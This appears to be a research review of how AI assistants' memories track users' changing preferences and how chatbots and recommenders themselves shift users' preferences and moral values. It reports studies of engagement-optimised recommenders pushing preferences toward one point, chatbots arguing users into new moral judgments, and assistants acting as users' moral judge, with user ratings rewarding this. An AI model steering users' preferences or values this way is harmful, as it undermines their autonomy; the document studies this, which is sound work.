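*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the extraction of personal details from 2,500 real conversations between people and chatbots. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, found 55% of the details that users stated directly but only 0.3% of those they implied. DeepSeek-v3.2 found 54% and 47%, respectively. Storing more doesn't solve the problem. The memory system EverMemOS captured 93% of the details on a list checked by human annotators, but only 5% of its notes matched anything on that list. All seven memory systems tested were also worse than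 the same model without a memory system at telling a user's real details from role-play, so a fictional character's tastes could overwrite the user's own.

In AlpsBench, a stored memory contains the user's words, a category, a confidence level and a label for whether the user stated or implied it. To handle change, a memory also needs a date and the situation it applies to, such as coursework. But the date shows only when the user said something. The student's memory from March may record her latest explicit statement about answers and still be out of date by October. Giving older memories less weight would reduce its influence, but would reduce the influence of her lifelong dislike of coriander just as quickly.

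### Why the old note often wins

Retrieval usually favours notes that resemble the question. When Xiao and colleagues hid one relevant memory among 1,000 irrelevant ones, keyword search found it 21% of the time and a standard search by meaning 49%. DeepSeek-v3.2, which read all the candidates, found it 95% of the time, but reading everything takes a lot of computation.

Resemblance is especially unhelpful after a change. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without contradicting it. In one, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. A question about commuting resembles the note about cycling more than the one about the leg. The researchers placed each pair of remarks in a long history and tested three abilities:

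- recognising the change when asked directly ("does the user still commute by cycling?")
- rejecting a false premise ("since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?")
- acting on the change unprompted ("can you suggest a commute plan for this week?")

LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems in the test, made errors in updating its notes, ranking them and using them to answer. When the new remark arrived, LightMem compared it with three stored notes, which included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases. It marked only 3.3% of those outdated notes for an update, so it revised the right note in about 2% of all cases. In the rest, both the old and new notes stayed in memory. For direct questions, LightMem retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but it ranked the old evidence first in 88.2% of cases and the new evidence first in only 5.2%. Even when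 it had retrieved the new evidence, it failed 56% of the direct questions, 79% of the open requests and 99% of the questions with a false premise.

Models that read the whole history also failed to apply changes they could identify. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score of the existing systems, at 55.2%. For pairs of remarks about the same attribute, such as where the user lives, it recognised 92% of changes when asked directly but rejected only 30% of false premises. Accepting the user's premise may sometimes be reasonable outside the test. If a real user writes "since I ride every day", the most likely explanation may be that her leg has healed. The case for accepting the premise is even stronger for preferences, because a request for "the usual detailed version" is good evidence that she wants it.

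Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, that updates outdated notes when a new remark arrives, before anyone asks a question. A language model examines stored notes on the same subject and on subjects the change might affect, then labels each one keep, stale, replace or unknown. The "unknown" label stops the assistant from relying on an old note even when there is no replacement. With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But on open requests, it scored only 32% and 43% for the two types of conflict, below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 71% and 55%. The test also can't show whether CUPMEM discards too much, because every scenario contains a conflict and none checks whether a system keeps notes that are still valid.

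An accurate memory also doesn't guarantee a reply the user likes. In *LikeBench*, by Rahman, Sun and colleagues (2025), DeepSeek R1 scored 28% higher with simulated users than Qwen3, although it remembered fewer facts about them and made more errors.

### HorizonBench

Li and colleagues designed *HorizonBench* to separate failures to update on a user's changed preferences from other errors. Their generator sets a simulated user's preferences and when life events change them, then writes six months of conversations to match. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing a connected group of two to five preferences. The user mentions the event without stating her new preferences, though some later conversations express them. Because the generator records every change, the researchers know which answer is correct.

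In one history, a restaurant owner goes through a breakup in September and tells the assistant that she likes stories and imagery when she needs support. By December, after several life events, the generator has changed her preference to step-by-step plans. She is nervous about a radio debate and asks for "a confidence jolt". Of the five possible replies, the correct one is a three-step plan. Another describes a lone advocate walking to City Hall at dawn, which fits her old preference, and the remaining three each fit a different style.

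The November 2026 version has 4,245 such questions about 360 simulated users, whose histories average about 4,300 turns. In 59% of the questions, the preference has changed. Of 25 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 52.8%, and ten scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. When a preference had changed, the old one accounted for 29.2% of wrong answers on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. Every model was less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

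Models were less accurate when given only part of the history. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% with the full history to 42.2% with the ten turns that keyword search ranked highest, 42.8% with the ten most recent turns, and about 40% with search by meaning. Across the five models tested, the old preference accounted for 37–47% of errors under these methods, up from 30–31%.

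Keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, less often than a random selection of the same size (22.1%). A conversation about a promotion may share no words with a question about tone. GPT-4.1 scored about the same when it answered using Mem0, a system that writes memories as conversations arrive (19.9%), as when it used the full history (19.3%).

### Is this a failure to update beliefs?

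Li and colleagues conclude that current models can remember what a user said without knowing what she prefers now. The main results support this only modestly, because the models averaged just 27.9% even on unchanged preferences, where there was nothing to update. If they had done equally well on changed preferences, they would still have answered nearly three quarters of the questions incorrectly.

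Assistants' tendency to choose the old preference when they answer wrongly also depends on which model wrote the questions. The old preference accounted for 38.2% of errors on questions written by OpenAI's o3, but 25.7% on those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% on those by Gemini 3 Flash. Claude and Gemini wrote 77% of the benchmark, and errors on their questions were spread almost evenly. The gap in accuracy between changed and unchanged preferences varied less, from 2.5 to 2.9 points across generators.

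Much of the overall difficulty comes from how the questions were filtered. The researchers kept a question only if five models all answered it incorrectly without the full history, which left 9.4% of the candidates. This removes questions that a model can answer from the options alone, but it also favours those in which a wrong reply looks more natural than the right one, so a model can score below chance. When only three of the five models had to fail, average accuracy was 38.9%, which is 11.9 points higher than on the strictly filtered o3 items. The old preference then made up 54.3% of errors, so the strict filter may hide some failures to update even as it lowers the scores.

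The designated answers could also be wrong, since an event rarely determines a single new preference. To check this, three annotators tried to infer the new preference on 60 items. At least two agreed with the designated answer on 86.7% of the items, and all three did on 70%. But their task was easier than the models', because they were shown which preference was in question, its earlier value and the user's side of the relevant conversation. Their agreement shows that people can usually infer the answer from this information, but not whether they would notice the change when reading the whole history. Ambiguous answers are still unlikely to be the main cause of the low scores, because the 25 models averaged only 29.9% on the 42 items where all three annotators agreed with the designated answer.

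The best evidence for the claim comes from an experiment on 200 items with two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. One version of each history kept only the conversations that expressed the old or new preference or described the event. Another version added one sentence in which the user states the change.

| Input | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
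| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, with the change stated | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Neither model scored higher with the shorter history, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. Stating the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. On nearly the same items, adding an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox made no difference to GPT-6 Astra's score but raised Gemini 4 Argon's by 4.6 points, so part of Gemini's gain may be unrelated to the change.

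The experiment therefore gives good evidence that GPT-6 Astra often fails to infer a change, and weaker evidence that Gemini 4 Argon does. But GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong after the user had told it her new preference. Some of those errors may come from unclear replies, because each model matched the generator's record about 82% of the time when it read a single reply and tried to name the preference expressed.

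The models' scores fell to 21.5% and 42.0% when they first wrote notes from the relevant conversations. The notes could be up to 400 words long, and the models were told to record any changed preference. Gemini 4 Argon picked the old preference 31.5% of the time when it answered from its notes, compared with 23.5% when it read the conversations themselves.

### When to infer a change and when to ask

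A benchmark can reward an assistant for inferring new preferences from a job promotion, but most promotions may not change the relevant preferences. In the survey behind HorizonBench, only about one event in six preceded a large shift in several related preferences, and that figure may include noise. If the true chance were one in six, an assistant that rewrote its notes after every event would be wrong five times in six.

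Hossain and colleagues' rule for when to ask gives a rough guide. If there is a 17.5% chance that a preference has changed and users' replies are wrong 10% of the time, asking lowers the chance of error by 7.5 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the interruption is less than 7.5% as bad as a wrong decision. If the chance of a change is 50%, that limit rises to 40%. A life event alone is therefore seldom a good enough reason to ask about the length of answers. The assistant can instead mark the note as uncertain, which takes no effort from the user, and wait until the old preference and the suspected new one call for different actions.

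Whether an assistant should ask before acting on a suspected change also depends on the stakes and how easily a mistake can be corrected. If it suspects that a busy user now wants short answers, it can try one and offer more detail, since she will see the result and her reaction is further evidence. Before buying something or sending a message in her name, it should ask, because she may not discover a wrong guess until it is too late to undo. When she states a change outright ("keep it short from now on"), the assistant should update without asking whether she means it, though it may need to find out whether the change also applies to coursework.

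Some remarks show a change in what a user can do without showing a change in her preferences. A user with a broken leg may love cycling as much as ever. The assistant should keep its note about cycling and add a temporary restriction, because she will want it to remember the preference when she recovers. Other remarks are too ambiguous to show what has changed. In one example from STALE, a user who had become used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives there. The user could equally be on holiday, so an assistant that needs a home address should ask.

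### What the other benchmarks can distinguish

Benchmarks for personal memory differ in which failures they can distinguish. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows preferences as they emerge and become more detailed. It tests an assistant before any relevant conversation, straight after the last one, and again after unrelated conversations. The first test shows how well the assistant guesses without memory, and a drop between the second and third indicates forgetting or interference. A simulated user can also correct the assistant, which shows whether a faulty memory needs one correction or many. *PERMA* provides less evidence about how assistants replace an established preference, because most of its events add or refine preferences.

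*Memora*, the benchmark in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), covers histories of a week, a month or three months. Unlike simple tests of recall, its score penalises the use of outdated memories, so a system can't do well by recalling everything.

*PersonaMem*, from *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), tests assistants with simulated users whose profiles change with events. According to *PersonaVLM* (2026), some questions are about a user's latest preference, while others are about the full sequence of changes or the reasons for them. An assistant that knows only the latest preference would fail the questions about sequence and reasons. The successor, *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), has 1,000 simulated users and focuses on preferences they reveal without stating.

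| Benchmark | Material | What it can distinguish | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| HorizonBench | 4,245 questions, 360 simulated users | Choosing the old preference from other errors | Best of 25 models: 52.8% |
| STALE | 400 scenarios, 1,200 questions | Recognising a change from acting on it | Best existing model: 55.2% |
| PERMA | 10 simulated users, 808 events | Guessing from remembering, and both from later forgetting | Linking related conversations beats searching raw ones |
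| Memora | Four language models and six memory agents tested | Valid memories from outdated ones | Models often reuse outdated information |
| AlpsBench | 2,500 real conversations | Failures of extraction, updating, retrieval and use | Best updating score: 0.78 out of 1 |
| PersonaMem | 20 simulated users, over 180 histories | The latest preference from its history and causes | Version 2: lower accuracy on changing preferences than on fixed ones |

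These scores are not comparable, because the tasks and the share of changed preferences differ. AlpsBench's updating score, for instance, also includes credit for keeping notes that should stay the same and for adding new ones. AlpsBench is the most realistic of the six, but even there a language model helped write the later dialogues in which users' details change. How well assistants follow changes that real people go through remains largely untested.

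### Keeping several explanations open

Most memory systems store one account of the user and have to decide whether to replace it. Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTrace*, instead keep five competing hypotheses in plain language, each with a weight. When a user chooses between responses, a language model scores how well each response would suit her under each hypothesis. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these scores into the probability of the choice she made, and the weights change accordingly:

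new weight ∝ old weight × probability of her choice under the hypothesis

After each update, the system rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

An example with three hypotheses shows how this works for the assistant user. Suppose that under each hypothesis, she has an 80% chance of picking the answer length it predicts and a 20% chance of picking the other. She first picks a short answer to a recipe question, then a short answer to a coursework question.

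| Hypothesis | Start | After the recipe | After the coursework |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants detail everywhere | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| She wants detail only for coursework | 30% | 48% | 24% |
| She now wants short answers everywhere | 20% | 32% | 65% |

The first choice mostly suggests that her preference depends on the subject. The second makes a general change more likely, but the system keeps the other explanations and can return to them.

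HyperTrace also skips turns that say little about preferences, such as greetings, and merges hypotheses that become too similar so that it can try new ones. At the end of a session, it blends the weights into a longer-term memory with topic labels. The session's share of the blend is

α = (1 − e^−n) · √(1 − H)

where n is the number of informative turns and H measures how undecided the weights are, from 0 (one hypothesis has all the weight) to 1 (all are equal). In the example, n is 2 and H is about 0.78, so the session gets 41%. Five informative turns that leave H at 0.2 would get 89%. A session of consistently hurried choices could therefore dominate the stored weights, although the topic labels limit where they apply.

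Shen and colleagues tested HyperTrace on 50 real people from PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which users chose between chatbot responses, and on 50 simulated users from PersonaMem-v2. After 20 turns, HyperTrace predicted 61.4% of choices on PRISM, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative, a running summary of the user's preferences. On PersonaMem-v2, the figures were 37.7% and 30.4%. Removing the step that skips uninformative turns lowered accuracy on PRISM to 50.5%, while removing topic labels lowered it to 55.7%. Running the method entirely on OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about 2.8 cents per turn. A mix of models halved that cost and still predicted 58.8% of choices.

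HyperTrace handled new topics and new sessions well, but the researchers did not report separate results for users whose preferences had changed, so these results don't establish how quickly it follows a lasting change. It also needs explicit choices between responses, which many assistants rarely collect, though it still outperformed the running summary, at 55.7% against 45.8%, when the researchers withheld 80% of the choices. It can't yet learn from a complaint such as "too long".

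The benchmark had marked a simulated user's habit of reading African literary classics as something the assistant should not remember. HyperTrace learned this restriction, but its final profile wrongly kept a hypothesis it had inferred from the same turn, that the user liked discussing postcolonial literature. An outdated preference could survive in the same way, through notes that an assistant inferred from it and did not revise.

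## How AI systems change the preferences they track

A system that tracks a user's preferences also influences them, because its output is part of her experience and experience shapes what she likes. Her changed choices then become new data for the system, and these data can seem to confirm a profile that was wrong from the start. Filters, change detectors and memory systems mostly treat preferences as if they changed independently of the system tracking them.

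### How a wrong guess can come true

Suppose a user chooses detailed answers 52% of the time, but a few careless taps lead her assistant to estimate 45%. It starts sending her only short answers, apart from an occasional comparison to check her profile. Suppose also that she gets used to what she sees, so that her rate moves a little each week towards the share of detailed answers she receives:

new rate = old rate + 0.05 × (share of detailed answers shown − old rate)

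After ten weeks of short answers, she chooses detail only 31% of the time. The assistant's prediction that she will pick the short answer was right 48% of the time at the start and is right 69% of the time now. A developer who checks the profile against her latest choices would conclude that it has become more accurate. Without the careless taps, the assistant would have sent her detailed answers, and by the same rule she would now choose detail 71% of the time.

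The 5% figure in this example is invented, and real users may tire of what they see often instead of coming to like it. To find out how much a system changes people's preferences, researchers need to know what would have happened without it.

### Estimating induced change

To estimate induced change, the part that is due to the system, researchers subtract the change in a comparison group:

induced change = (users after − users before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

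Say the rate of choosing detail falls from 60% to 48% among an assistant's users, and from 60% to 55% among comparable people without the assistant. The assistant's estimated effect is then −12 − (−5) = −7 percentage points, because the other five points of the users' decline would have happened anyway.

It is hard to measure how an assistant changes people's preferences because its users may differ from non-users in other ways. Someone who starts a demanding job may begin to use an assistant and also begin to want short answers, so anyone comparing users with non-users would wrongly attribute the job's effect to the assistant. Random assignment solves this problem for groups, because new jobs, bad moods and changing fashions then affect people with and without the assistant equally on average. If each group has 500 people who each make one choice, a difference of seven percentage points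 between the groups' final rates is a little over two standard errors.

Random assignment can estimate an assistant's average effect on users' preferences, but not its effect on one user, because researchers can't observe her both with and without the assistant over the same period. An average effect of −7 points, like an average shift in an opinion survey, doesn't show whose preferences changed or by how much. Taking the assistant away from her for a month and measuring her preferences again doesn't help much either, because a lasting change would remain.

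### A simulated comparison for each user

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed that, before releasing a new recommender, a company simulate how it would change users' preferences. They train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates a user's preferences at the next step, and an assumed rule for how users choose turns the estimate into a probability of choosing each item. They then let the new recommender pick the next items, draw a simulated choice, add it to the user's history and repeat.

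They then compare the forecast with "safe shifts", changes that the designers are willing to trust. One candidate is no change at all. Another is the "natural" shift, which they approximate by simulating the same user with a recommender that shows random items. The distance between the two paths is

D = Σ (engagement under induced preferences − engagement under safe preferences)

where the sum runs over time and both terms refer to the items the user chose with the new recommender. If an item is worth 0.9 to her as she has become, but would have been worth 0.5 to her as she would have been, that step adds 0.4. The designers can subtract a penalty for this distance when they train the recommender. Because the terms can be negative, D mainly catches shifts that make users easier to please. A shift that made her like the items less would lower it.

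In simulations, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point. A recommender optimised only for the next click did this less. By the researchers' metric, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the next-click one, which scored 40% worse than a recommender trained with the penalty. The learned forecasts were almost as accurate as forecasts that used the true rules of the simulation.

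Carroll and colleagues did not test their method on real users, and it depends on an assumed rule for how users choose and on past data that resemble what the new system will show. Random recommendations also influence users, so they only approximate having no recommender. A list of safe shifts will leave out some good ones, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, so the penalty can discourage harmless or helpful changes. Later researchers have measured shifts in real people, but the 2026 chatbot trials compare groups afterwards, and none tests a system trained with such a penalty.

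### Preferences about using AI

Several of these trials test whether people who use AI come to prefer using it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned them a partner for a five-minute text chat, largely at random and regardless of their stated preference. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The analysis covers 944 people in two experiments, one using OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

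The gap of almost 25 points is not all induced by AI. The paper's counts show that before the conversation, about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had preferred an AI. Preference for AI therefore rose by only about two points in the first group and fell by about 17 in the second, and the difference between these changes is 19 points. Much of the movement may have come from pleasant conversations with strangers. The later question also used slightly different wording, and without a group that had no conversation, it is impossible to divide the effect between the two kinds of partner. (Assignment was not perfectly random either, since people whom the software could not pair with a human within three minutes went to the AI group.)

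Some of the shift probably reflects new information. After talking to an AI, people rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected. Someone who wants support as much as before, but now thinks a chatbot can give it, has changed a belief and the preference that depends on it.

These answers came straight after one conversation, so the effect might have worn off within days. In a longer trial that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the month, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could name both AI and people.

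| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Their own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Over the month, the preference for AI rose by 11.6 points in the group that had personal conversations and fell by 1.2 points in the non-personal group, a difference of 12.8 points. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT every day, so this difference is an effect of the conversation topic. The comparison can't detect an effect common to all three groups, but the small change in the non-personal group gives no sign of a large one.

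Before the trial began, the personal group was already 11 points above the non-personal group, an unusually large gap for random groups of about 330 people. Dropout may explain this, since the analysis includes fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled. If people who disliked discussing their lives with a chatbot left the personal group, those who stayed would start with a stronger preference for AI and might also be more likely to shift further towards it. After adjusting for people's initial answers, the researchers still found that the odds of choosing AI at the end were three times as high in the personal group, but this adjustment can't fully correct for selective dropout. They also measured people's stated preferences rather than whom they turned to.

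People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end. However, the amount of validation was not randomised. A user who is warming to the chatbot may confide in it more and so receive more sympathy, which would produce the same correlation.

### Exposure or personalisation?

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether personalisation adds to such effects. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another's had a summary of a survey the user had filled in beforehand, and a third's had no information about the user.

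Over the five days, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent and useful. Closeness rose by 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 points from the first session to the last, and neither form of personalisation measurably changed that rate. After the study, people in all groups also found it more acceptable to share intimate information with a chatbot or to seek friendship from one.

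Akbulut and colleagues attribute these shared changes to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but they randomised only personalisation and had no group without a chatbot. The changes could also come from thinking about relationships every day, getting used to the questionnaire or the order of the topics. The evidence that personalisation made little difference on average is stronger than the evidence that exposure caused the rise.

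Personalisation affected a few outcomes. The researchers report that people became less comfortable asking other humans for advice if their chatbot either had no information about them or remembered earlier sessions, but not if it used the survey. After adjusting for where people started, the survey group ended 0.30 points more comfortable asking experts than the group without personalisation. The difference for asking friends was not statistically significant.

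Users disclosed more personal details with each session, and the number grew faster with the chatbot that had a memory. This analysis was exploratory and did not correct for multiple tests. If the result holds up, remembering what people say encourages them to say more, which gives the system more information to personalise with.

Differences between groups can also have causes other than personal data. People in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice after the first session, even though the memory-based chatbot had no earlier sessions to draw on. The memory group's initial reluctance probably came from the instructions telling the model how to personalise.

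### Changed values

A woman who starts confiding in a chatbot may have the same values as before and simply have found the nonjudgmental listener she always wanted. To show that an AI system changes people's values, researchers need evidence about the standards by which people judge. Two experiments from 2026 looked for this evidence in moral judgment.

For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules (deontology) and the other from overall consequences (utilitarianism). In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

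Half of the dilemmas involve a harmful act with better overall results, and half a harmful act that does not pay off. A method called process dissociation uses the two halves to separate two inclinations. In its usual form, the scores are

utilitarian score U = share of harms rejected when they don't pay off − share rejected when they do

deontological score = share of harms rejected when they do pay off / (1 − U)

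Someone who rejects nine of the ten harms that don't lead to a better overall outcome and five of the ten that do has a utilitarian score of 0.4 and a deontological score of 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83.

Each chatbot moved people towards its own principles. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The first had shrunk by about 40% and the second by about a quarter, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight. People judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered a conclusion about a particular case without adopting the principle behind it.

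The second study, with 274 people, tested whether the effect spreads to other questions and included a group that judged the dilemmas without AI. Compared with that group, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontological inclination. This increase was associated with less support for ten of 11 proposed policies, including looser abortion laws, compulsory organ donation and stricter gun control. The variety of these policies suggests a general reluctance to approve new measures. The consequence-based chatbot raised utilitarian inclination but had no such indirect effect on policy views. These estimates assume that the change in moral inclination caused the change in policy views, but the researchers randomised only the chatbots people used, not their moral inclinations. They also measured everything in one session, so they did not show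 that the effect on policy views lasts.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued against each person's view, urging leniency if they had rated an act above five and strictness if they had rated it below five. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, ratings of the acts for which the chatbot had urged leniency fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 at the follow-up. For 26 people who also had acts rated below five, ratings of those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation and were 4.7 at the follow-up. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot barely changed.

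This design has a weakness, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway. If a rating of 8 is partly a mistake, the next one will probably be lower with or without a conversation. Ratings of the neutral acts averaged about 5.5, so upward and downward movements of this kind would largely cancel out there. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. They also claim that the effects grew over the two weeks, but the changes between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

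People's views on how severely to punish the same acts did not consistently change with their moral judgments. A shift in moral standards would probably have affected views on punishment too, although people can judge an act less harshly without wanting a lighter penalty. Lyu and colleagues' policy results are therefore better evidence of a change in values. In both experiments, the researchers instructed the chatbots to argue for a particular moral view, so neither shows how much an ordinary assistant changes its users' values.

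### Moral judgment in ordinary conversations

The largest source on everyday use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The study used language models to look for "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when users hand their moral judgments over to the AI. It does not count preferences that apply only in a specific instance as values.

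Each conversation receives one of four ratings. At "none", the AI helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives. At "mild", she sometimes asks for its opinion but makes the final decision herself. At "moderate", the AI has become the judge of right and wrong, and at "severe", she systematically leaves moral judgment to it. In typical cases, users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong, and the chatbot called a partner "toxic" or told them to leave the relationship.

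Several things do not count as disempowerment under the study's definitions:

- a change in behaviour, if the person still sees her situation accurately and acts on her own values
- the loss of a skill that those abilities don't depend on, such as navigating by the stars after switching to GPS
- deference in itself, such as a child's to a parent
- circumstances that fail to match a person's values, such as living too far from her friends

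Severe cases occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The researchers found no case in which a value judgment had demonstrably become distorted. Their method could detect such a case only if the user expressed regret or a similar reaction in the same conversation, and someone who had fully adopted the chatbot's standards would have no reason to do so. The finding is therefore weak evidence of how often values change.

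The ratings are also approximate. In a validation test, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Because the study has no comparison group, it can measure opportunities for influence but not how much change the AI caused.

The study does provide evidence about the last step of the feedback loop. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Developers who train on such ratings may reward the behaviour, whether or not users would endorse it on reflection.

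### Different pushes for each user, or the same push for everyone

A personalised system can push users in opposite directions. Under the 5% rule, a user who starts at 48% and gets only short answers falls to 29% in ten weeks, while one who starts at 52% and gets only detailed answers rises to 71%. Their average stays at 50%. If a randomised trial compared many such pairs with people who didn't have the assistant, and looked only at group averages, it would show no effect, although the system had moved each of its users by 19 points.

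Comparing the spread of preferences in the two groups would reveal the effect. Researchers can also score each change by whether it goes in the direction the system was pushing, as Teng and colleagues did for their chatbot. In the DeepMind study, too, personalisation could have made some people feel closer and others less close, even though it had no average effect on closeness.

A shared system that pushes everyone the same way moves the average preference. For example, if an update makes ChatGPT's answers shorter, many users may come to prefer short answers at the same time. Measuring this effect is difficult because even non-users may be affected: they read text that the chatbot wrote and pick up habits from friends who use it. Suppose users' preference for detail falls by 12 points and non-users' by five, but three of those five points come from the chatbot's indirect influence. Subtracting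 the non-users' change from the users' change gives an induced change of −7 points, when the true figure is −10. Once nearly everyone uses the system, researchers can only compare preferences before and after its introduction, which can't separate the system's effect from other trends.

A developer can keep a comparison group temporarily by giving an update to a random subset of users first. Comparing the two groups shows what the update changed, but not how the system as a whole has changed people's preferences since they began using it.

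### When people want to be changed

A large induced change in preferences is not necessarily harmful. Someone who asks an assistant to teach her to enjoy mathematical proofs wants her preferences to change, and a person in therapy may hope to stop avoiding company. A system that kept its users as close as possible to their initial or "natural" preferences would hinder both of them.

How an AI system changes people's preferences matters, as well as how much. In their review of research on persuasion by language models, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) distinguish rational persuasion, which openly appeals to reasons and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. They add that there may be no sharp line between the two, for example when someone selects true facts to support a case. A trial can estimate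 how far people's views shifted, but a good argument and flattery could produce the same shift.

Attempts to limit an AI system's influence may themselves influence people. Shi and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could encourage users who discuss their emotions with it to reach out to other people as well. If the advice made users more willing to confide in friends, the chatbot would have induced that change too, and many of them might welcome it.

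## Updating shared models, and the risk of value lock-in

A developer who offers everyone the same chatbot has to decide when and how to update it as people's preferences change. An outdated model no longer reflects what people want, and if it also influences them, it can slow that change. Value lock-in occurs when a system keeps people close to their earlier values and hinders further change. It is harder to notice than an outdated model, because people who stay close to the old values give feedback that seems to confirm those values.

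### Ways to follow a changing public

New feedback, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings behind OpenAI's April 2025 update of ChatGPT, is the easiest source of information to collect. It arrives all the time, but only from people who choose to rate, so changes in the mix of raters affect it.

Surveys cost more, but the developer chooses whom to ask and can return to the same people later. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, cites a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, which found that human preferences vary much more than the responses of the language models tested. Developers would need to repeat such a survey to learn whether that gap is growing.

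Developers can also ask the public to help write a model's principles. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 project involving Anthropic, researchers trained a model on principles drawn from public deliberation. Tomašev and colleagues report that the model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard tests such as maths. However, its principles still reflect the views of one public at one time.

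Most written principles come from the companies themselves. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Both set out objectives, prohibitions and ways to resolve conflicts between them. When a company revises such a document, outsiders can compare the two versions, which they can't do with a reward model. The 2026 constitution also notes that clear rules are more predictable but can "fail to anticipate every situation", while judgment can adapt to new ones. A model that relies on judgment may therefore cope with a new circumstance before anyone revises the document.

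### Why new ratings may leave a model's values unchanged

A revised document or a new set of ratings has no effect until the developer trains the model on it. Training after the initial phase usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, and in preference training, it learns from comparisons between answers. Developers may be tempted to save money by repeating only the second stage with fresh ratings.

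In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined which stage of training sets the values a model expresses. They trained four open models with 3–8 billion parameters and saved copies during training. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. "Values" here means the positions a model takes in its answers.

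Supervised fine-tuning changed these positions early. When one small Llama 3 model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca instead, a set of synthetic instructions, barely increased neutral answers but raised the share of supportive ones by 15 points. Both datasets were intended to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular views on immigration.

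These positions largely survived preference training on two common datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. Bhatia and colleagues describe the further change as minimal, but some of their figures show larger shifts. On abortion, no share moved by more than 13 points, while on climate change one training method raised support by 27 points.

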